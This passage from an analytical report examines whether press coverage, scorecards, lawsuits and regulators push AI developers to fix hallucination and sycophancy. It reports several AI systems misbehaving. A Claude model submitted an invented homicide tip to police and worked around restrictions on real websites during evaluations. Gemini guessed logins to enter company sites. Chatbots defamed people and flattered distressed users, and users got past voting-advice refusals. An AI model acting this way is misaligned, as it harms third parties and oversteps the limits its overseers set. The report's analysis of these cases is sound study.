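NPR also posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for voting advice. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, which often included a claim to be "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to at least some of the voters. Anthropic said that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated the default instructions on its website to improve such answers. Those instructions are a surface fix, and NPR's experience suggests that users can easily get round a refusal.

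Another change to Claude came too early to be a response to the October figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on October 14, describes the company's election safeguards. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Claude would use data on polling places and other voting logistics from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. This is also a surface mitigation, but a sensible one, because voting rules change between elections and training can't cover a deadline that a state sets afterwards. An underlying fix would make the model more likely to warn users that its information may be out of date when it can't look up the answer.

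Errors like these affect more people as an election approaches. Anthropic found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting during one week before the October post. The share was more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A developer that waits for bad publicity in the last week before an election will have little time to retrain its model.

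In an earlier test from 2024, described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most of the testers judged about half of the chatbots' answers on elections to be inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, told Californians that they could vote by text message. The two tests used different questions and standards, so their figures can't show how much chatbots improved in between, but they do show that some leading products were still giving voters wrong information two years after the earlier criticism.

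### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the case. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and added that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

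Anthropic discovered Claude's false homicide tip on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police in early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and news outlets covered the story as far away as Singapore, where The Straits Times published *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

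Anthropic had made the case public itself on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), together with other cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic thinks the model wrote the tip only as example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, the tip doesn't meet this report's definition of deception, though it would still have misled a detective who read it.

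Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its tests. These steps limit what a model can access but don't change its tendencies. A Claude model without internet access can't send a false tip to the police, but it may be just as likely to write one.

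That was a reasonable first step. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic accepted that alignment training alone is not yet enough. The risk is that once the story has faded and the company's monitoring works, Anthropic will have less reason to find out why the model invented a witness.

News coverage can't have caused the suspension, because Anthropic announced it in the same report that revealed the tip. The prospect of coverage may have influenced the decision, and the company's own concern about the incidents may have too. Anthropic also reported changing some of its training exercises, but only after the more serious break-ins described earlier.

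Journalists can also uncover faults a company has kept quiet about. In May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed login details and got into three real companies' websites during a security test. Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny cites. Google says the model stopped each time.

### Safety scorecards

Scorecards are meant to keep up the pressure on companies by grading them repeatedly. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

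Meta received an F in the index's first edition, in December 2024, and a D in July 2025. Elon Musk's xAI rose from D− to D. Between the two editions, Meta published a framework for managing severe risks and xAI published a draft of one. These changes followed low grades, but both companies had promised such frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first grades came out. The index also changed its indicators between editions, so a small rise in a grade is hard to interpret.

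The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers somewhat better evidence of influence, because companies published new information in response to its questions in 2024. But both indexes mostly grade what companies do and publish, so neither shows that a low grade made a model more honest. The face-analysis audit tested the products themselves, so a company could improve its result only by changing how its software classified faces.

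A scorecard for honesty could work the same way. It would test named competing models on the same kinds of questions every few months and publish how often each one invented facts, gave in to mistaken users or misreported its own work. Companies could then see whether a competitor had overtaken them, and buyers could see whether a promised fix had lasted.

### Does publicity fix only the named example?

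Critics of publicity worry that companies will fix only the errors that get publicized. For example, a developer embarrassed by one invented court case can block that case in an afternoon without stopping its model from inventing others. The face-analysis research partly supports this worry.

*Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies' software on a new set of photographs. Amazon and Microsoft had the smallest differences between groups in classifying gender, the task for which earlier audits had publicly criticised them. Both had released new versions after researchers published their error rates. Amazon's result is especially useful because it had been one of the two comparison companies in 2018.

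The improvement therefore carried over to photographs the earlier audits hadn't used, so the companies had done more than correct the published examples. But *Saving Face* found large differences between groups on other tasks, and suggests that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors publicly test. A US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms also found differences on a related task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones.

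For language models, this suggests that publicity about false voting deadlines could improve answers about elections in general and still leave a model inventing drug doses. How critics publish a fault can also affect how broad the fix is. A newspaper that prints ten court cases that a model invented gives the developer a list of ten things to block. If the newspaper reports an error rate for legal questions, keeps most of the questions private and announces that it will test the model again in six months with new questions on law and medicine, blocking individual answers won't help the developer much.

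Repeating a test takes more work than running one embarrassing story, and a newspaper may lose interest once the story is no longer new. The voting researchers, though, planned to keep collecting answers from the same seven products through Election Day and publish a third report.

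## Do lawsuits over false or harmful answers push developers towards real fixes?

People who say that an AI model's answers harmed them have sued OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI. Developers have won or settled the main American suits that have ended, and the others are still pending. Several companies changed their products while a suit was pending, mostly by adding restrictions. The legal rule determines whether a lawsuit gives a developer more reason to improve its model or just to add a warning, and courts haven't agreed on a rule.

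### What the injured person has to prove

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this harms someone. The injured person has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American courts traditionally apply that rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

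Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, such as a missing warning or a dangerous design. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. A New York University law clinic proposed the second test for a chatbot's false statements, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025).

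A developer can defeat a claim about a missing warning by displaying one, but a claim about design may require it to show that nobody could reasonably have built a safer model. Negligence rules mainly reward developers for keeping up with their competitors, while strict liability rewards whatever reduces harm at the lowest cost, which may be retraining or a filter.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, the lawyer's client, who never saw the chat, could have done almost nothing to prevent the error. The cheapest avoider might be the lawyer, who can look up a citation in a minute, but the developer may be able to make such inventions rarer for every law firm at once.

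### Should the developer or the user pay?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this choice mathematically. In their model, an expert such as a lawyer chooses between a safe course (settling a case) and a risky one (going to trial) that benefits the lawyer but may harm the client. An AI tool recommends one or the other. Its advice is correct when the tool is reliable, but no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates.

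The lawyer can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the tool more reliable, but the lawyer can't see how much.

If the lawyer is liable, she checks whenever checking is worth its cost. The developer invests nothing, because a buyer who can't see the extra reliability won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests until

cost of one more unit of reliability = q × H / 2

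Here q is the chance that the risky course is harmful, and H is the size of the harm. The right-hand side is divided by 2 because a hallucinating tool recommends the risky course only half the time. If the lawyer's checks catch a share m of hallucinations, the right-hand side shrinks to (1 − m) × q × H / 2. A liable developer therefore has less reason to improve its tool when users check its answers well.

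The table applies the model to the values behind one of the paper's graphs, treating them as thousands of dollars. The risky course earns the lawyer $4,000. In 30% of cases, it also causes the client $20,000 of harm and costs the lawyer $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The joint gain is what the lawyer and developer have left after paying for checks, investment and harm.

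| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the lawyer check? | Chance of harm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lawyer | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | $1,120 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | $987 |
| 80% | Lawyer | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | $2,044 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | $2,189 |

Making the lawyer liable works better with the weaker tool, because her checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would, while making the developer liable works better with the stronger tool. The two rules do equally well when the tool starts out about 65% reliable. Even with the stronger tool, clients are harmed more often when the developer is liable, although the tool becomes more reliable. The joint gain is still higher because the lawyer saves the cost of checking and the better tool leads her to pursue more good cases.

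De Chiara and colleagues prove a more general version. For risky decisions like this one, making the user liable can be the better rule only if it leads the user to check, and once the technology is reliable enough, making the developer liable is always better. They also consider making the developer liable only when the user has checked, which encourages checking, sometimes too much. But once a tool is so good that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing.

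Most of this depends on the assumption that buyers can't see how reliable a tool is. If they could, they would pay more for a more reliable one, and making the user liable would also give the developer the right incentive to invest in reliability. Honest disclosure and competent audits could therefore partly replace developer liability.

The model also assumes a single developer and an expert who correctly judges the odds. Many chatbot users are not experts, and the sycophancy experiments described earlier suggest that they often don't notice when an answer is misleading. The model represents reliability as a single number, so a filter that catches hallucinations counts the same as retraining.

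### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. Likewise, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands.

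Weil thinks following best practice isn't enough when nobody yet knows how to make models reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its model causes even if it took every precaution its competitors take, so it has a reason to look for better ones.

Weil also wants punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a small harm reveals the risk of a catastrophe. In one example, an AI system can't honestly recruit enough people for a drug trial, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a similar system could have deceived people on a far larger scale. This would make small deceptions expensive, but a court would have to estimate the damage from a catastrophe that never happened.

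Weil disagrees with De Chiara and colleagues less than it seems, because they consider different cases. Weil is mostly concerned with disasters that strike bystanders, who have no chance to check anything, while De Chiara and colleagues model an expert user who can check and whose checks often work.

In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel first asks whether the market fails at all, since chatbots might become accurate quickly enough without legal pressure. If they don't, lawmakers have to choose between regulation, liability and a mixture, and then between strict liability and a rule based on fault. That second choice depends partly on whether the victim could also have prevented the harm. Sarel notes that checking whether a source exists takes effort and possibly some expertise, so a professor may be better able to do it than a teenager.

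Sarel also warns against tying liability too closely to regulation, because companies may then do more than a rule sensibly requires to avoid being sued. Under a rule about honesty, for example, a developer could add so many warnings to a chatbot that nobody reads them.

### How much did disclaimers help OpenAI?

*Walters v. OpenAI* was one of the first American rulings on whether a developer is liable for a hallucination. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

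Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the ruling at length. The court gave three separate reasons for its decision, and the disclaimers matter most to the first.

The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned that it could be wrong, and Riehl knew from experience that it made things up. The lawsuit was also newer than the model's training data. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

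The judge also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters gave no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and he didn't challenge an OpenAI expert who called its efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading". The judge counted both warnings and work to reduce hallucination among those efforts. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

OpenAI would therefore probably have won without any disclaimers. The disclaimers still made its defence easier, and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, emphasised OpenAI's "meticulous" warnings when it announced the victory. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had objected that a gossip can't escape blame by starting with "I don't know if this is true or not".

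Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, suits of this kind would be pointless. OpenAI is also so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it, and a developer in that position gains little in court from being much more accurate than its rivals. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the disclaimer argument to weaken as people come to trust AI and use it in everyday decisions. Oddly, a developer whose model had earned people's trust would then get less protection from its warnings.

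### False claims about people and businesses

Later defamation cases have stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Unlike Walters, the company says people believed the false statement and that it lost money as a result.

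Google moved the case to federal court, and that July Wolf River asked for it to be sent back to state court. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes that request as still undecided. There is no reported ruling on whether Google is liable.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not addressed the underlying problem. Meta and Starbuck settled that August, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

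Starbuck's suit against Google is continuing after the judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026. Starbuck says he first complained to Google in December 2023 and sent its legal department two letters in mid-2025 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). His complaint lists 22 later answers containing false claims, including invented sexual assaults and a criminal record. Google argues that a disclaimer covers its AI's answers, but Starbuck's complaint didn't mention one. The judge had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true, so the decision doesn't settle how much protection a disclaimer gives.

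Those complaints to Google may matter later, because a public figure suing for defamation in the United States has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is easier to prove if the company kept repeating the claim after the victim complained in writing. But the company's cheapest response to such a complaint is to block answers about that person rather than fix the model.

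James Keene, a former FBI operative, also says that Google kept making false claims about him after he complained. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his defamation suit go ahead in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, which alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, were still making false claims about him late that month, including that he was serving a life sentence. In January 2026, Google had told a federal judge in Chicago that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026).

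In June 2026, a Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google, that users know AI can be wrong and can check its sources. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google did not correct this after the publishers sent a formal demand. The court said the cited sources didn't support the claims, and it treated the summaries as Google's own statements, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Google is appealing.

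The Munich court made the disclaimer useless as a defence but didn't require Google to improve its model. Its temporary order forbids Google to repeat the false statements and sets fines of up to about $285,000 for a violation. Google can obey by blocking a few sentences without fixing the underlying fault, which can then harm another business. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects answer engines to respond by no longer naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That would prevent some false claims, but small companies with common names might disappear from the answers.

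### When a company's own chatbot misleads a customer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held a company responsible for a false answer from a chatbot it had deployed. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. Air Canada refused the refund because its real policy required customers to apply before they flew.

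Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that it had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024, seeing no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Under this ruling, a correct statement elsewhere on a website doesn't excuse a chatbot's wrong answer. That gives deployers a reason to want accurate chatbots, and they may in turn press developers for better models. But the case dates from before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot was probably a simpler kind of program. The damages were also tiny. Suppose a chatbot costs 10,000 customers $100 each, and 20 of them sue and win. The company pays $2,000 for $1 million of harm, so it has little financial reason to retrain the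 chatbot.

### Harm to users

Suits over harm to users go further, because they challenge the chatbot's design. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbot characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product when the complaint concerned its design, but not when it concerned the ideas a chatbot expressed. That distinction could help someone who sues over a chatbot's tendency to flatter users more than someone who sues over a single false statement.

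The parties agreed to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in January 2026 without publishing the terms. Because they settled, no court decided whether the design was defective.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim negligence and strict product liability, and allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

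If a jury accepts that defence, a developer will have a reason to add more helpline referrals, but less reason to change a model that gives the referral and then goes on agreeing with a desperate user. If the jury finds the design itself defective, referrals alone won't protect the developer.

In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine v. OpenAI* with 11 similar suits and paused them until another judge could take charge. Seven of the plaintiffs in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

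Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe four more that private plaintiffs filed in October, the same day eight state attorneys general announced their own.

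In a separate case, a woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended while the court considered a longer ban. A court can impose and enforce a block like that within days, but it would find it much harder to order a company to make its model less flattering and check that it had complied.

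### What the companies changed

No known change to a model resulted from *Walters* or the American suits against Google, but other companies made changes during or after their cases.

| Case | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | Meta took on Starbuck as an adviser | Effect on the model unclear |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The chatbot had disappeared from the website by April 2024 | Withdrawal |
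| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A more cautious model for teenagers, then a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Possible underlying fix, then a restriction |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Parental controls, then further training on conversations with people in distress | Restriction, then an underlying fix if OpenAI's results hold up |

OpenAI's retraining is the strongest example. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, the company said it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how its models respond to distress. It reported that 65–80% fewer answers fell short of its standards. One of the problems it targeted was emotional reliance on the chatbot, which is close to the complaint about sycophancy.

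But OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests. It also faced heavy press coverage and had already promised to reduce sycophancy after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update that April. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post about improving its safeguards, so some of that work had evidently begun earlier. The lawsuit may have sped up the retraining, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

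### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet tested it on a chatbot.

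The directive is much less favourable to disclaimers than the *Walters* ruling. Its introductory text says that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the public is entitled to expect a certain level of safety. A company also can't exclude its liability by contract, and developers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this should rarely help with hallucination or sycophancy,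 since developers have known about both for years.

The main weakness of the EU's Product Liability Directive as an incentive for honesty is that it covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for a damaged reputation or a purely financial loss. A European case like *Raine* could qualify, but cases like *Walters*, *Wolf River* and *Moffatt* would have to rely on other laws. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in a broader range of cases.

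It is also unclear whether a false answer counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that wrong advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is advice of the same kind. An injured user could reply that the answer came from faulty software, which the new directive covers. If courts accept the developer's argument, the directive will do little to reduce hallucination.

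### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Even a strict rule helps only people who can prove causation, which is especially hard with flattery. In the letter-writing experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies raised the share of people who withheld an apology from 25% to 50%. If flattery never talked anyone into apologising, half of those who withheld an apology after being flattered would have withheld it anyway. The chance that flattery made the difference for any one of them is therefore 50%, and civil courts generally require more than 50%.

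Statistics alone won't show that a chatbot probably caused a particular person's serious injury unless the chatbot more than doubles the risk of that injury. Chat logs can help by showing what the chatbot said just before the harm, but they can't show what the person would have done without it. OpenAI raises that question when it points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

Defamation by a chatbot is also hard to prove, because the chatbot may give different users different answers and the victim rarely sees them. Starbuck relies partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replies that the AI's account is unreliable. Google may well be right, but it has much better records than Starbuck of what its AI told people.

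Nobody has measured whether lawsuits reduce error rates, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Google's hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark fell sharply in 2026 while the company was fighting several defamation suits, but being scored on the benchmark may have given Google a reason to make that change. The benchmark also doesn't test the search summaries at issue in several of the suits.

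A better study would compare a developer that had been sued with rivals that hadn't, before and after the case. Settlements could make this possible if plaintiffs asked the developer to let an outsider test the model every six months and publish the error rate, instead of accepting money and a block on their own names.

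## What can regulators require or punish when a model misleads people?

A person who sues over a false answer usually has to show that it harmed them. Regulators can often act without an injured person, which helps with faults that do a little harm to many people. Regulators can pursue a company for false claims about its model, such as an exaggerated accuracy rate, or for false statements the model makes.

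Regulators can punish a developer's exaggerated claims about its model more easily than the model's own statements, because laws against deceptive advertising already cover the developer's claims. Few laws cover what a model says, and in the United States the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can add. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. Courts haven't settled how far the same protection extends to a chatbot's answers.

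### False claims about accuracy

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for their doctors. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. It advertised a hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and found that the company's accuracy claims were probably wrong and might have deceived the hospitals.

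Pieces and the state settled in 2024. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* gives the terms:

- When Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure.
- It must tell customers what types of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and what limitations and risks it knows of or could reasonably discover.
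- It must warn customers about misuses that make errors more likely.
- It must not misrepresent the accuracy of its products.

The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Pieces paid no fine, and the agreement doesn't require its software to make fewer errors.

Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It says it reported its hallucination rate accurately, using a system that classifies errors by severity, and that the industry has no standard classification for summaries of this kind. An advertised error rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Suppose a program writes 100,000 summaries, 2,000 of them contain an invented detail, and the company considers only one of those severe. It can correctly advertise an error rate of either 2% or 0.001%. A hospital that knows which definition the company used can ask about the 1,999 summaries that the lower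 figure leaves out.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained similar terms from Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate on all types of AI text, according to the FTC's notice of the case (2025). The National Law Review reports that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is barely better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

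The final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. Workado can comply by retraining its tool on ordinary writing or by deleting the 98% figure from its website.

Both settlements therefore demanded better-supported claims rather than better products. Rules like these in effect penalise the gap between what a company claims and what its product does:

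penalty = P × (real fault rate − claimed fault rate)

A company that claims a 1% error rate when its software errs in 5% of answers can correct the discrepancy by improving the software or by admitting to 5%. Admitting it costs almost nothing unless customers then leave. Enforcement against false accuracy claims should therefore work best where buyers compare error rates, as a hospital might. It should be much less effective for consumer chatbots, whose makers can advertise without giving any accuracy figure.

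Regulators could still use these rules to examine a developer's claim that it has fixed a fault. If the developer advertises that its model "hallucinates 60% less", the FTC could ask which tests support the figure and whether the developer ran them with its filters on. A developer that had only added a filter would then have to say so or withdraw the claim.

### What 42 attorneys general asked for

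In December 2025, attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" from their models (Attorneys General, 2025). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) gives the group's size as 42.

The officials linked chatbots to several deaths, a poisoning and hospital admissions for psychosis. They partly blamed training that relies too heavily on users' ratings. They warned that the companies might be breaking existing state laws on product defects, missing warnings, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

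They define a delusional output very broadly, as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including answers in which a chatbot presents itself as human. An invented court case would count, and the misleading answer about vacuum cleaners described at the start might too.

The officials asked the companies to commit to the letter's 16 demands by January 16, 2026. The table sorts the demands that matter most for honesty.

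| Demand | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type | None; surface mitigation |
| Tell users when they have received a harmful sycophantic or delusional answer | None; surface mitigation |
| Train the people who rate answers to follow a policy on sycophancy | Could reduce the tendency to flatter |
| Test models for these faults before release | Could lead to retraining if the company acts on bad results |
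| Recall a model if the company can't stop dangerous outputs | Removes the faulty model from use |
| Accept independent audits, and let outsiders test models before release and publish without company approval | Could expose a cosmetic fix |
| After finding a fault, publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and tests | Shows whether the company changed the model |
| Separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and judge leaders partly on safety | Could make managers more willing to pay for a fix |

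Publishing the changes to training would best separate real fixes from cosmetic ones, because a company that had only rewritten its system prompt would have no training changes to list. Training the raters also looks promising, since the Meta researchers' study of rating data found that some groups of raters reward flattery much more than others. Recalls are feasible, because OpenAI returned its users to the older GPT-4o in about a day.

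The demand for tests is weaker than it looks because the officials asked for "reasonable and appropriate" tests without naming any or setting a maximum fault rate. A company could therefore choose an easy test. The demand for warnings is the easiest to check but the least useful.

A letter also has no legal force. A company that rejected all 16 demands would pay nothing until a state sued it and proved that it had broken an existing law. Eight attorneys general later announced lawsuits against OpenAI, in October 2026, and California, which hadn't signed the letter, sued in November, partly over the company's safety promises.

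### False statements as inaccurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to some of a model's own statements. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors promptly. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, that person can complain to a regulator without proving a financial loss. The rule doesn't cover a wrong drug dose or a made-up scientific finding, because neither is information about a person.

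Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to use the accuracy rule first. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false. Twelve days later it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. One was a tool that let people have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI provided a form and an email address, and said it was still researching how to make corrections. Correcting a language model is harder than correcting a database because there is no single entry to edit.

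The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), sets out OpenAI's defence. OpenAI said it had warned users since launch that ChatGPT was not a reliable source of facts, removed unreliable material from its training data, and trained its models to refuse requests for private information about people. It also argued that nobody could make a language model completely accurate.

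The Garante relied on a European task force's view that such warnings are useful but don't release a company from the duty of accuracy. OpenAI's disclaimers therefore helped it much less here than in the *Walters* defamation case. The Garante accepted that OpenAI had taken some steps to reduce the effects of inaccurate answers, but considered the problem far from solved.

The Garante still didn't punish OpenAI for inaccuracy. By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, and under the GDPR the regulator in a company's main EU location leads cross-border cases. The Garante considered ChatGPT's false statements a continuing breach, so it sent that part of the case to the Irish regulator. The Garante's €15 million fine covered other breaches, such as failing to inform users properly and not checking their ages.

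The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, in March 2026. It held that Italy should have handed over the entire case once Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal.

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) argues that the ruling may leave some breaches that no regulator can act on, because Ireland had no connection with OpenAI when those breaches began and ended. That problem should matter less for hallucination. If a model keeps making false statements about people, the breach is ongoing, so the Irish regulator can act.

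It has been slow to do so. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. Austria tried to settle the matter, then passed it to Ireland. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached an Irish complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

The group's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a user had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. That case also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026. Kleanthi Sardeli, a noyb lawyer, argued that a disclaimer doesn't excuse the underlying fault, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

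In the Norwegian case, noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false statement and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. Plaintiffs in most of the lawsuits described earlier wanted money or a block on their own names instead. The regulator would have to word a fine-tuning order carefully, or OpenAI could comply by training the model to say nothing about this one man.

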